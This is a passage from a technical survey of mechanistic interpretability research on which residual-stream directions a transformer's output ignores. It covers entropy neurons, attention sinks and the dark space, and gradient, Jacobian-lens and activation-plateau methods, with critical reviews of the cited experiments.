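Stolfo and colleagues found neurons that work this way and studied six of them in the last MLP of GPT-2 small. Earlier researchers had named them entropy neurons, after the entropy of the output distribution, which is higher when the model spreads probability over more tokens. These neurons have unusually large output weights that lie almost entirely in the near-kernel. Training penalises large weights, so these would probably have shrunk if they had no effect.

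To separate the two routes, they set each neuron to its average activation and measured the change in loss twice. Letting LayerNorm recompute its scale as usual gives the neuron's total effect, while freezing the scale leaves only the direct effect through the unembedding. For 100 randomly chosen neurons, the two effects did not differ significantly. For the entropy neurons, the direct effect was much smaller than the total effect, and for some it was only a small fraction of it.

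The normalisation accounted for about 80% of the entropy neurons' effect in GPT-2 small, Llama-2-7B and Phi-2, but only 30% to 40% in Pythia and Gemma, where most of the effect passes directly through the unembedding.

One neuron in GPT-2 small acts as a hedge, slightly increasing the loss when the model is right but preventing very large losses when the model is confidently wrong. It is especially active on repeated text, where the next token is easy to predict. Stolfo and colleagues gave the model a 100-token passage twice and capped the neuron's activation on the second copy at its average over the first. The entropy of the model's predictions on the second copy fell by up to 70%. For six-token phrases that recurred in ordinary web text, entropy fell by at most about 20%.

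If entropy neurons work through normalisation, they should have no effect in a model without it. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, replaced LayerNorm's varying scale in GPT-2 models with a constant, one LayerNorm at a time, and fine-tuned the model after each replacement. In the resulting models these neurons are inactive, as the explanation predicts. The loss on a filtered test set rose by only 0.03 to 0.10 nats, so GPT-2 can be retrained to work nearly as well without this way of controlling confidence. The original GPT-2 still uses it, though, and retraining a model to work without a subspace doesn't show that the original model ignored it.

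Only part of the near-kernel controls confidence. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) examined features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rebuild each activation from a few active features. Some features in the near-kernel changed the output's entropy much more than random features did, while others had a negligible effect when ablated. Those others may be ignorable, but unchanged entropy doesn't establish this, because two tokens can swap probabilities without changing the entropy.

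### The first token as an attention sink

Before the final layer, attention heads and MLPs also read the residual stream, and they can read directions that the unembedding hardly reads. A head's attention weights must add up to 1, so even a head with nothing useful to copy must put its weight on some token. In many models it puts most of it on the first token, often a special marker that starts every text. Researchers call such a token an attention sink.

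Cancedda traced how the sink forms in the 13B Llama-2 model. At the first position, the MLP in layer 3 adds a very long vector that lies almost entirely in the dark space. Later heads can detect this vector through their keys, although the unembedding would hardly read it. The vector stays in the residual stream until the last few layers erase it and write a next-token prediction in its place.

Other models show a similar sequence. According to *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026), the first token's activation grows abruptly at one layer, then points in almost the same direction on every input, and sinks appear in the layers that follow. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) tested the connection by removing what the first MLP of LLaMA3 8B adds to the first token's activation. The activation's norm then stayed about the same as that of other tokens, instead of growing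 roughly a thousandfold, and no sink formed at any layer.

Two of Cancedda's experiments show how much of the dark space's importance comes from the first position. When the filter acted only on the first token, removing the last 5% of the spectrum still caused a clear jump in the loss. The other experiment swapped the filtered parts between prompts, at the same layer and position, instead of removing them. The first token is the same in every prompt and can't attend to later ones, so the swap left its vector unchanged but altered all the others. Including the last 5% in the swap caused no such jump. Cancedda concluded that the dark space exists mainly to make attention sinks possible.

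Patching the first token's vector from another input or replacing it with its mean would change nothing, because the vector is the same on every input. But removing its dark part can change the output. With a 5% filter after layer 3, the 13B model wrote the year 1969 over and over in response to one prompt. Cancedda suggests that heads without a sink copy too much from earlier tokens, which would explain such repetition.

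Losing the first tokens can be even worse. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) describes how, when a model keeps only the most recent tokens to save memory, its perplexity (the exponential of the loss) rises by orders of magnitude once the first few tokens drop out. Keeping four of them restores it. Many of the heads that attend to the first token may still be dispensable. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that such heads cluster in redundant parts of the network, even though removing the token itself can badly degrade a model.

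How strongly a model needs a sink depends on its design. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) found that models with fewer but larger heads formed stronger sinks, apparently because larger heads have more room to separate the sink's key from the others. Some newer models have a gate that lets a head output nothing, which removes the reason for a sink, so the Llama-2 results may not apply to these models.

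Cancedda also tried keeping the dark space and removing the 25% of directions just above it. After layer 12 of the 13B model, this raised the loss from 2.47 to 2.74, which Cancedda counts as low. But it also raised the perplexity by 31%, from about 11.8 to 15.5, so these directions are ignorable only if an increase that large is acceptable.

### The dark space at later tokens

If the dark space serves mainly to form sinks, its contents at later tokens might be ignorable. Kuleshova and colleagues argue that they are not, and that they show how much a model relies on the text in its prompt. Their measure is the dark part's share of the activation's length,

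$$\mathrm{DMR}(h)=\frac{\|P_{\text{dark}}h\|}{\|h\|},$$

where $P_{\text{dark}}$ projects onto the dark space. They call it the Dark Matter Ratio.

They built a detector, DarkLens, that uses the ratio to find answers and summaries that the source text doesn't support. It gives each generated token a score that rises with the MLPs' influence on the predicted vocabulary and falls with the Dark Matter Ratio. The idea is that MLPs supply remembered facts, while a high ratio indicates use of the source text. The response's score is the average over its tokens.

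The tests covered six open models with 4 to 13 billion parameters. The measure was AUROC, the probability that an unsupported response gets a higher score than a supported one, so 0.5 is chance. DarkLens reached 0.71 to 0.77 on questions from MS MARCO, 0.58 to 0.66 on CNN/DM news summaries and 0.65 to 0.71 on one-sentence XSum summaries. On MS MARCO, the ratio alone did as well as the ratio combined with the MLP score. When Kuleshova and colleagues replaced the dark space with equally large subspaces from the middle of the spectrum, the AUROC was only 0.50 to 0.57.

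So the dark space carries information about reliance on context, but the detector is only moderately accurate. On MS MARCO, a simple baseline using the model's output probabilities reached 0.67 to 0.75. More importantly, a detector can use information that the model never uses, like the topic that $x_3$ might record in the toy model. The same caution applies to *HARP* (2025), which also detects hallucinations from directions that the unembedding filters out.

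Kuleshova and colleagues therefore also intervened on two of the models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, leaving the first token unchanged. In one test, the models read 64 random tokens followed by the same 64 tokens, which they normally copy almost perfectly. Swapping the dark parts between sequences in four consecutive layers cut Qwen's copying accuracy by up to 95%. The effect on Llama was smaller. As a control, they swapped a subspace from the middle of the spectrum, sized so that the swap raised the loss on ordinary text by the same amount. This left Qwen's copying largely intact.

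Another test measured how often the model preferred a passage's answer when the passage contradicted a well-known fact, such as by naming the wrong actor for *Crocodile Dundee*. For comparison, the models also answered yes-or-no factual questions without a passage. The intervention shuffled the dark parts among the positions of each prompt in layers 20 to 23. The table shows the share of questions on which the model preferred the passage's answer (first two rows) or the true answer (last three).

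| Task | Qwen, unchanged | Qwen, control | Qwen, dark | Llama, unchanged | Llama, control | Llama, dark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ-Swap (passage) | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.65 |
| ConflictQA (passage) | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.54 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| Cities (no passage) | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Sports (no passage) | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Celebrity (no passage) | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.95 |

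In Qwen, the dark intervention impaired the use of passages far more than the control did, even though it changed only 205 dimensions and the control changed 2,648. Shuffling just the 32 darkest directions lowered the NQ-Swap figure from 0.88 to 0.76. This is good evidence that Qwen uses the dark space when it reads from its prompt. The evidence for Llama is weaker, especially on ConflictQA.

It is less clear that the dark space is specific to context. Shuffling positions may disturb the factual questions less just because they are short and come without a passage. Asking the same questions after an irrelevant passage would be a fairer comparison. The intervention also didn't make the models favour their stored knowledge. The probabilities of the remembered answer and an unrelated but plausible one changed almost identically, as if the models had simply lost access to the passage.

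The swaps and shuffles change the dark part's direction as well as its length, so they don't show that the model uses the ratio itself. Kuleshova and colleagues tested this more directly by strengthening the dark part, weakening everything else and restoring the vector's original length. Both models then preferred the passage's answer more often, though in Llama the effect peaked at a small change and declined with larger ones. The opposite change made both models rely on the passage less. Each change also alters the rest of the vector, so the experiment can't completely isolate the effect of the dark part.

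These results can be reconciled with Cancedda's swap experiment, in which disturbing later tokens caused no jump in the loss. Kuleshova and colleagues also found that most of their interventions hardly affected the loss on ordinary text. The loss depends only partly on copying and reading from a passage, so a model can lose much of its ability to do either while its average loss barely changes.

Nobody has yet traced how the dark space contributes to reading from the prompt. Kuleshova and colleagues suspect that it influences later attention heads. *Context Copying Modulation* (2025) reports that ablating entropy neurons changed whether models answered from the prompt or from stored knowledge more often than ablating random neurons did, which suggests another possible route at the end of the network. Neither route shows up in the unembedding's singular values, so a small direct effect on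 the logits is not enough to show that a direction is ignorable.

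## What do gradients say about which directions matter?

Gradients measure how fast the output changes when an activation moves a very small distance in a given direction. They account for every later computation that affects the output, including the attention heads and normalisation steps that the unembedding's singular values leave out. They can also reveal a dormant direction, along which the activations never vary. A small average gradient suggests that the output ignores a direction but doesn't prove it, because the output may still respond to larger changes, or to small ones on rare inputs.

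### Ranking directions with the Jacobian

Let $h$ be the activation at the chosen site and $y$ the vector of logits. The Jacobian $J(x)$ is the matrix of derivatives of $y$ with respect to $h$ on input $x$. Its entry in row $t$ and column $i$ is the rate at which logit $t$ changes as the $i$th number in $h$ increases. Adding a small vector $\delta$ to $h$ therefore changes the logits by about $J(x)\delta$, and the squared length of that change is $\delta^\top J(x)^\top J(x)\,\delta$.

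The Jacobian differs between inputs, so the next step is to average over them:

$$\Sigma=\mathbb E_x\big[J(x)^\top J(x)\big].$$

The eigenvectors of $\Sigma$ are perpendicular unit vectors $v_1,\dots,v_d$ in activation space. The eigenvalue $\lambda_i$ is the average of $\|J(x)v_i\|^2$, so it measures how fast the logits change, on average, as the activation moves along $v_i$. The directions with the smallest eigenvalues are the ones the output may ignore.

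In the toy model with output $x_1+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)+x_4$, the gradient is $(1,0,0,1)$ on every input, because $x_2$ is always negative in the data. $\Sigma$ therefore has one nonzero eigenvalue, with eigenvector $(1,0,0,1)$. The three-dimensional space with eigenvalue zero contains both exactly ignorable directions, $x_3$ and $(1,0,0,-1)$. The gradient also shows that the output responds to $x_4$, which removal and patching missed. The method is wrong only about $x_2$, which has a gradient of zero even though raising it by 3 changes the output.

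Applied mathematicians have long used this calculation to simplify functions with many inputs. In *Active subspace methods in theory and practice* (2013), Constantine and colleagues evaluate a function's gradient at a set of points, then rotate the input space to separate the directions along which the function varies strongly from those along which it is relatively flat. The directions of strong variation span the "active subspace", and a simpler function of those directions alone approximates the original. Principal component analysis finds the directions along which data vary most, and *Shared active subspace for multivariate vector-valued functions* (2024) compares the calculation to applying that analysis to gradients.

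If an eigenvalue is exactly zero, the function is constant along that direction over its whole domain, according to *Discovering an active subspace in a single-diode solar cell model* (2014). That guarantee requires an average over the whole domain. For a language model, we can only average over activations from a sample of texts, so a zero eigenvalue shows only that the derivative along that direction is zero at those activations, as it is for $x_2$.

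Some functions have no active subspace. *Global sensitivity metrics from active subspaces* (2015) recommends sorting the eigenvalues and cutting at the largest gap between them, because a random sample of gradients estimates the subspace accurately when the gap is large. Without a clear gap, the cutoff is arbitrary.

### Measuring changes in probabilities

Like the unembedding's singular values, $\Sigma$ counts every token equally. To measure changes in the predicted probabilities instead, we can put $J\delta$ into the small-change formula for the KL divergence, which is half the probability-weighted variance of the logit changes. This gives

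$$D(P\,\|\,P_\delta)\approx\tfrac12\,\delta^\top G\,\delta,\qquad G=J^\top\big(\mathrm{diag}(p)-pp^\top\big)J,$$

where $p$ is the vector of token probabilities. The matrix in the middle is the Fisher information of the softmax, and $G$ carries it back to the layer under study. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *FishBack*, derive an equivalent formula. The gradient of the KL divergence itself would be no use here. The divergence has its minimum, zero, when nothing changes, so all its first derivatives are zero there.

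The weighting can reverse the ranking. In Xu's example with "cup" and "glass", the activation's two numbers have entries of 36 and 2 in $\Sigma$. At the activation $(1,0.5)$, their entries in $G$ are about 0.08 and 0.79, so the second number matters more for the prediction.

*The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (Picozzi, 2026) compared the formula's predictions with the measured KL divergence in 99 combinations of model, depth and prompt, using models with 125 million to 1.5 billion parameters. Without fitting a scale factor, the ratio of measured to predicted change had a median of 1.000 and ranged from 0.948 to 1.224. For small enough changes, then, $G$ accurately measures how much the prediction moves.

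Wang and colleagues also tested larger changes. They steered models between verb forms, such as from "run" to "runs", using the smallest change, as measured by $G$, that shifted the verb form by a set amount. They then repeated this with all directions weighted equally. For the same shift in verb form, the second method typically disturbed the other tokens' distribution more. Its median KL divergence was 1.3 times as high in GPT-2 small, 1.8 times in Llama-3-8B and 2.5 times in Qwen3-8B. The method using $G$ gave the lower divergence in 70% to 87% of cases.

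Directions that have little effect on the output according to $G$ usually still affect it less than other directions do at the step sizes that steering needs. But Wang and colleagues compute $G$ separately for each case, so their results don't identify a fixed subspace that we could ignore on all inputs. They could calculate $G$ exactly for GPT-2 small, but in a model with 8 billion parameters this would take thousands of Jacobian–vector products at every step, so they used an approximation.

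### Counting the directions that matter

A spectrum of eigenvalues rarely splits neatly into large values and zeros, so researchers use soft counts. Write $p_i=\lambda_i/\sum_j\lambda_j$ for each eigenvalue's share of the total. The effective rank is the exponential of the entropy of these shares, and the participation ratio is the inverse of the sum of their squares:

$$r_{\mathrm{eff}}=\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i\Big),\qquad r_{\mathrm{PR}}=\frac{\big(\sum_i\lambda_i\big)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}=\frac{1}{\sum_i p_i^2}.$$

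The effective rank and the participation ratio both equal $n$ when $n$ eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero. Otherwise they differ, because the participation ratio squares each eigenvalue's share of the total, which gives small eigenvalues less weight. For eigenvalues 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, the entropy is about 0.358, so the effective rank is $e^{0.358}\approx1.43$. The squared shares add up to 0.8182, so the participation ratio is $1/0.8182\approx1.22$.

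The difference is much larger for spectra with a long tail. The second column of the table is for 1,000 directions with eigenvalues $1,\tfrac12,\tfrac13$ and so on.

| Count | 0.90, 0.09, 0.01 | 1,000 eigenvalues falling as 1/rank |
|---|---|---|
| Nonzero eigenvalues | 3 | 1,000 |
| Directions needed for 95% of the total | 2 | about 690 |
| Effective rank | 1.43 | about 180 |
| Participation ratio | 1.22 | about 34 |

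Picozzi found long-tailed spectra in models from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. At the final activation, the eigenvalues of the Fisher information fall roughly in inverse proportion to their rank between ranks 2 and 80. A spectrum like this has no clear gap between the directions that matter and those that don't, so we could describe the same model as using a few dozen directions or several hundred, depending on the cutoff.

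The effective rank and participation ratio also don't depend on the tolerance. Multiplying every eigenvalue by 1,000 changes neither count, although the directions outside the main few would then change the output much more. Picozzi's effective dimension includes a threshold $\alpha$. It sums $\lambda_i/(\lambda_i+\alpha)$ over the directions, so a direction counts for more when its eigenvalue is larger relative to $\alpha$. For the three-eigenvalue spectrum, the sum is 1.46 with $\alpha=0.1$ and 2.90 with $\alpha=0.001$.

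Another problem is that the eigenvalues depend on the units of the activation. Suppose a model has two outputs, $y_1=a$ and $y_2=0.1\,b$. The eigenvalues are 1 and 0.01, and the participation ratio is 1.02. If $b$ is instead stored at one tenth the size and the weight applied to it is ten times larger, the model computes the same function, but both eigenvalues are 1 and the participation ratio is 2. Picozzi points out that the weights can compensate for any invertible linear change of coordinates in this way. Such a change preserves the number of eigenvalues that are exactly zero, but not the ranking of the others.

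We could fix the units by measuring each direction relative to how much the activations normally vary along it. That would suit someone who wants to explain the model's ordinary behaviour. But it would give a dormant direction such as $x_4$ zero weight, losing one of the main advantages of gradients over patching.

### An estimate for Gemma-2-2B

*Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations* (Sarkar and Deka, 2026) defines a layer's causal dimensionality as the effective rank of $\Sigma$, and estimates it at about 1,990 of 2,304 dimensions for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. If this were right, the model's output would ignore almost no direction at that layer across ordinary text. The paper also reports a participation ratio of about 280, which would suggest that the output ignores most directions.

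Sarkar and Deka got both numbers from sparse autoencoders rather than from the Jacobian's spectrum, because computing $\Sigma$ exactly would take about 2,300 backward passes per input, which they considered impractical. The autoencoders had seven dictionary sizes, from 16,384 to 1,048,576 features. For each feature, they multiplied its activation by the gradient, took the absolute value and averaged over 200 prompts. This attribution score estimates how much switching the feature off would change the output.

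They then counted the features above a fixed threshold. From the smallest dictionary to the largest, the counts were 328, 240, 171, 532, 488, 763 and 1,427. They fitted a curve to the last four counts and took the value at which it levels off, 1,990, as their estimate. The participation ratio of 280 measures how concentrated the attribution scores are.

The count nearly doubled the last time the dictionary doubled in size and shows no sign of levelling off, so the plateau lies outside the measured range. The fit has only two degrees of freedom because it estimates two parameters from four points. The bootstrap interval runs from 545 to 5,130, and its upper end is more than twice the total number of dimensions.

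Sarkar and Deka acknowledge that 1,990 is only an order-of-magnitude figure, but they call its ratio to the number of dimensions robust (between 0.77 and 0.86 in two fits). The ratio can't be more robust than the estimate, because it is the estimate divided by a constant, 2,304. Its interval runs from 0.24 to 2.23.

The method's count of features can also differ from the effective rank, because several features can point in nearly the same direction. In another series of dictionaries, the count reached 28,801, which Sarkar and Deka attribute to more features being active per token. Because the score includes the feature's activation, a feature that is never active scores zero, however strongly the output would respond to it. Sarkar and Deka also tested the procedure on an artificial model with 50 known causal directions, and it recovered none of them.

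Their claim that causal dimensionality doesn't grow with model size has even less support. They found 328 causal features in both Gemma-2-2B and the larger Gemma-2-9B because they set the threshold in each model to select the top 2% of 16,384 features. They acknowledge this too, and rely instead on the similar shape of the two score distributions. That similarity may be real, but it doesn't show how many dimensions either model uses.

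The number of high-scoring features grew 4.35-fold across the dictionary sizes, while the number of features that were active at all grew 15.6-fold. But this result depends on the threshold for a high score. With a threshold a tenth as high, the number of high-scoring features grew 21-fold, and the result failed a robustness criterion that Sarkar and Deka had fixed in advance. The evidence therefore doesn't establish whether most dimensions of this layer matter or only a small fraction.

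### The Jacobian lens

An averaged Jacobian can also show which words an activation tends to make a model say. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) introduced this method, the Jacobian lens, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. For a layer $\ell$, they compute how a small change to the residual stream at one position affects the final residual stream at the same position and every later one. They average the resulting Jacobians over positions and 1,000 prompts to get a matrix $J_\ell$. The lens multiplies an activation by $J_\ell$, then applies the model's final normalisation and unembedding to get a score for every token in the vocabulary.

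Each token $t$ also has a direction at that layer, $v_t=J_\ell^\top u_t$, where $u_t$ is the token's row of the unembedding. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) shows that, to first order, moving the activation along $v_t$ raises that token's score fastest on average.

The lens averages $J$, while $\Sigma$ averages $J^\top J$. If a direction raises a logit by 1 on half the inputs and lowers it by 1 on the other half, its average effect in $J_\ell$ is zero, but its average squared effect is 1. A direction with little average effect in $J_\ell$ could therefore still have large effects that differ between contexts, so the lens alone can't show that the output ignores it. Averaging $J$ suits the purpose of the lens, which is to find words that an activation promotes across many contexts. It so favours "coherent" features, as Ostrow, Qian and Liu (2026) find in *A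 Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*.

Averaging over all later positions can also dilute an effect that appears at only one of them. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) breaks the lens's readout down into predictions of a few concepts over a short horizon, which suggests that effects on much later text contribute little to it.

### What lies inside and outside J-space

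A vocabulary has more tokens than the residual stream has dimensions, so the lens directions may span the entire stream. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define J-space as the vectors we can build by adding positive amounts of a few lens directions, usually no more than 25. J-space isn't a linear subspace, because the sum of two such vectors may need 50 directions. In Claude Sonnet 4.5 and related models, the J-space part of an activation accounts for at most 10% of the variance.

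Some of the interventions seem to support the conclusion that the remaining 90% is ignorable. In one experiment, Gurnee and colleagues asked the model to think of an item from a category, such as sports, and name it. They split the model's representation of each concept into a J-space part and a remainder, then swapped one or the other for the corresponding part of a different concept. Another experiment used questions with an unstated intermediate step. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model has to identify the spider first, so replacing its representation of a spider with that of an ant should change the answer from 8 to 6.

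The table shows how often a swap had the intended effect. In the naming task, a swap counted as successful if the new item was among the model's five most likely outputs. In the two-step questions, the new answer had to be the model's most likely output. For the last column, Gurnee and colleagues also held the relevant J-space coordinates at their original values, so that later layers could not write the new concept back into J-space.

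| Task | Swap inside J-space | Swap outside | Swap outside, J-space held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming a chosen item | 59% | 5% | 0% |
| Two-step questions | 61% | 28% | 6% |

In the naming task, the J-space part made up only 6% to 7% of the concept's variance, so variance is a poor guide to what the output depends on. But the remainder also affects the output. Swapping it changed more than a quarter of the two-step answers, mostly because later layers turned the swap into a change inside J-space.

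Other tasks depend on the remainder rather than J-space. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model text with lines of a fixed width. When asked how many characters a line had, the model answered correctly, and swapping the count in J-space changed its answer. When it continued the text instead, it broke the lines at about the right width, but no numbers appeared in the lens and the same swap had no effect. The model must have represented the width in a form the lens doesn't detect.

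Gurnee and colleagues found a similar pattern when they removed J-space content. At each position, they removed the ten most active lens directions across a band of layers, except those for tokens the model was already likely to output. With the widest band, accuracy on two-step questions fell to almost zero, but performance on multiple-choice questions, sentiment classification and judgements of grammar was essentially unaffected.

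### Rescaling the layers

Mazaheri (2026), in *Gathered, Not Admitted*, raises an objection to any measure based on the size of the lens matrix. Take a network with residual stream $h_\ell$ at layer $\ell$, and choose a positive number $a_\ell$ for each layer. We can construct another network that computes exactly the same function but has the residual stream $a_\ell h_\ell$, because each block normalises the stream before reading it. If the last layer's factor is $a_{\mathrm{final}}$, the lens matrix becomes

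$$\tilde J_\ell=\frac{a_{\mathrm{final}}}{a_\ell}J_\ell.$$

Mazaheri checked this on Qwen3.5-9B by doubling the residual stream from layer 20 onwards. The logits changed by at most $1.4\times10^{-5}$, which is rounding error, but the average diagonal entry of the lens matrix at layer 19 doubled. So a larger Jacobian at one layer than at another isn't evidence that the layer with the larger Jacobian matters more. The rescaled network needs an extra multiplication on the path that carries the stream forward, so it isn't quite an ordinary transformer, but it has the same inputs and outputs.

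The objection doesn't affect the lens's word rankings, because the final normalisation removes the factor. It doesn't affect the effective rank or participation ratio of a single layer either, since both depend only on the relative sizes of the eigenvalues. But Picozzi's more general point does apply to these two measures, because we can also stretch different directions within one layer by different amounts.

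Mazaheri also tested whether a large change in the lens's readout means a large change in behaviour. Mazaheri gave Qwen3.6-27B a passage and a table that assigned a symbol to each of several languages, and asked for the symbol of the passage's language. Mazaheri then patched in activations from a prompt whose passage was in another language. At layer 39, patching the residual stream, the attention block's output or a single head's output moved the lens's readout towards the new language by the same amount to within 12%. But the effect on the answer differed by a factor of 7.4. Patching the residual stream changed the answer to the new language's symbol in 29 of 80 pairs, whereas patching the attention block's output did so in 1.

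### Along the differences between real activations

If models use the directions along which their activations vary, gradients should be larger along those directions than along random ones. *Features that Make a Difference* (Olmo, Wilson and colleagues, 2024) tested this in GPT-2, using the gradient of the loss at residual-stream activations to measure how fast the loss changes in the direction from one real activation to another. From layer 3 onwards, the loss changed significantly faster in these directions than in random ones. This held even when the random directions were drawn to match the covariance of real activations, so variance alone doesn't explain the result.

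The comparison suggests that arbitrary directions are more likely to be ignorable than directions along which real activations differ. A test with random directions can therefore make a model look less sensitive than it is to the changes that occur in practice.

Olmo and colleagues also found that equally long perturbations of an MLP's output could differ in their effect by up to three orders of magnitude depending on direction. Much of this spread follows from geometry, so it is weak evidence for a large subspace that the output ignores. The loss is a single number, so at any one activation, every direction perpendicular to its gradient has no first-order effect. In GPT-2 small, these directions span 767 of the 768 dimensions. The gradient differs between activations, so a direction with no first-order effect at one can have a large effect at another. Only an average over activations, such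 as $\Sigma$, shows whether any direction has little effect across all of them.

### What first derivatives miss

A derivative describes only very small changes. The output may stay flat near an activation but respond to a larger change, as with $x_2$ in the toy model and in the activation plateaus that researchers have observed in real models. Olmo and colleagues found that the gradient predicted the effects of small perturbations better than those of large ones.

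Derivatives can also miss interactions. In the earlier example $f(a,b)=ab$, if $a$ and $b$ are both zero on all the data, the gradient is always zero, so $\Sigma$ wrongly identifies every direction in the plane as one the output might ignore.

The errors may be worst among the weak directions, the ones we would like to ignore. Sarkar and Deka compared their gradient-based scores with the measured effects of activation patching on 1,000 features. The rank correlation was above 0.95 among the top 5% of features but 0.84 overall. With ablation instead of patching, the correlation was only 0.36 when they replaced features with zero. It was 0.19 when they used the mean, which was not distinguishable from no correlation. A low gradient score may therefore be a poor guide to what happens when we remove a feature.

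Averaging can hide a direction that matters a lot on a few inputs. Suppose the output has a derivative of 10 along one direction on one input in 10,000 and zero on all others, and a derivative of 0.1 along another direction on every input. The average squared derivative is 0.01 in both cases, so the two directions rank equally under $\Sigma$. In a sample of 1,000 independent inputs, there is also a 90% chance that none has a nonzero derivative along the first direction, which would make its estimated eigenvalue exactly zero.

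## Do larger changes also leave the output alone?

Derivatives describe only very small changes, so researchers also push activations over realistic distances and measure how the output changes. In most of the models they have tested, the output hardly moves at first and then changes abruptly. A limited change in almost any direction can therefore leave the output nearly the same, even if the model depends on that direction.

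### Pushing an activation along a direction

The experiment replaces an activation $x$ with $x+\alpha d$, where $d$ is a unit direction, and runs the rest of the model. Repeating this with larger values of $\alpha$ gives a curve of the effect against the length of the change. The effect is usually the KL divergence between the original and new predictions, or the distance between the original and new activations at a late layer.

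Every KL curve starts flat, even if the model doesn't dampen the change, because the divergence grows with the square of $\alpha$ when $\alpha$ is small. The distance at a late layer grows in proportion to $\alpha$ instead, which makes it easier to see flatness that comes from the model dampening the change. Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues chose the distance because they found that KL curves tend to obscure the flat regions (*Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, 2024).

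Adding a vector usually also changes the activation's length, which affects the next normalisation step. To avoid this, many experiments rotate the activation towards a perpendicular direction $d$ by an angle $\theta$:

$$x(\theta)=\cos\theta\;x+\sin\theta\;\|x\|\,d .$$

Changing an activation's angle can have different effects from changing its length. *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations* (2026) reports that in Pythia models with 410 million to 1.4 billion parameters, changing the angle increased the loss up to 42.9 times as much as changing the length did. However, changing the length did more damage to subject–verb agreement, and other model families behaved differently.

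Rotation also shrinks the activation's original component, which is down to half its length at 60°. A large enough rotation would therefore change the output even if the model ignored $d$ completely. Rotations are good for comparing directions, but they can't show that the model ignores a direction no matter how far the activation moves along it.

### How the baseline decides the result

We need to know how the output responds to an ordinary direction before we can call another direction unusually sensitive. Uniformly random directions give every dimension equal weight, but real activations vary much more along some dimensions than others. Sampling random directions with the data's covariance corrects for this. The difference between two real activations is a more realistic comparison still, because the model's own inputs produce it.

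Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, pushed GPT-2 activations either towards another real activation or towards a random point drawn from a distribution with the same mean and covariance as the data. The output changed sooner when the push was towards a real activation. They took this as a sign that the model is more sensitive along its features, the concepts it represents as directions.

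Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, found a flaw in that comparison. Both directions had the form $x_{\text{target}}-x$, so every push also removed part of $x$. Halfway to the target, the activation is $\tfrac12x+\tfrac12x_{\text{target}}$, so only half of $x$ remains. Their revised baseline pushes along the difference between two other activations, $x_1-x_2$, which leaves $x$ in place.

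They tested both versions on about 2 million tokens at the input to layer 6 of GPT-2 small, where two activations are about 82 units apart on average. The changes were up to 101 units long. Directions computed by subtracting $x$ changed the predictions more than those that weren't. Without subtracting $x$, differences between real activations had almost the same effect as differences between random ones with matching covariance. Those covariance-matched differences had more effect than uniformly random directions. Heimersheim later added to the original post that the baseline may explain much of the post's result about sensitive directions.

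Replacing an activation with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction changes GPT-2's predictions much more than a uniformly random change of the same length does. Earlier work described this difference as pathological. The revised baseline weakens that conclusion because its effect was much closer to the reconstruction's, although how close varied between layers.

Lee and Heimersheim also pushed activations along the directions of autoencoder features that were inactive in the text. All the autoencoders' features had more effect than uniformly random directions, but only some had more effect than the covariance-matched baseline. Features from autoencoders that use fewer features at a time had larger effects. Features from autoencoders trained to preserve the model's output had no more effect than those from ordinary autoencoders, though one might expect them to have the most. So in GPT-2, an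 autoencoder direction isn't reliably more important than an ordinary direction of variation.

### Activation plateaus and stable regions

The other finding from 2024 has held up better. Heimersheim and Mendel changed the activation after the first layer of GPT-2 small, at the last position of ten-token texts, starting from either a real activation or a random point drawn from a distribution with the same mean and covariance. When they rotated a real activation in a random direction, the KL divergence barely changed until about 40°, by which point the activation had moved about 68% of its own length. From a random starting point, the divergence rose almost immediately. They called the flat region around a real activation an activation plateau. Both divergence curves have zero slope at the very start, so the KL formula can't explain the difference between them.

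Giglemiani and colleagues measured where the flat region ends. They took 1,000 base activations at the same site and moved each towards another real activation in steps of 0.5 units. On average, the distance at the final layer grew fastest at step 41, after the activation had moved about 21 units. This was about halfway to the target, which was typically about 40 units away. When they moved activations towards random points with matching statistics instead, the distance grew fastest at step 52. Both sets of directions are calculated by subtracting the base activation, so the doubt that Lee and Heimersheim raised applies to the gap between steps 41 and 52.

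They also built artificial activations from autoencoder features. The plateaus around these were weaker than those around real activations, even when the features matched real ones in how often they were active and in the angles between them.

In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024), the experiment runs from one real activation, $A$, to another, $B$. With $F$ for the later layers, the distance from the original output is

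$$D(\alpha)=\big\|F(A)-F\big(A+\alpha(B-A)\big)\big\|,\qquad 0\le\alpha\le1 .$$

For prompts with quite different continuations, such as "The house at the end of the street was very" and "The house at the end of the street was in", the curve is flat near both ends and jumps sharply in between. For "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the curve is close to a straight line. Janiak and colleagues conclude that dissimilar prompts lie in separate stable regions and similar prompts share one.

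That reading is plausible, but these examples include only three pairs of each kind. The curves also show the change as a share of the total, so a straight line could mean either a small change in the output or a large one. In larger Qwen2 models, the difference between similar and dissimilar prompts was smaller.

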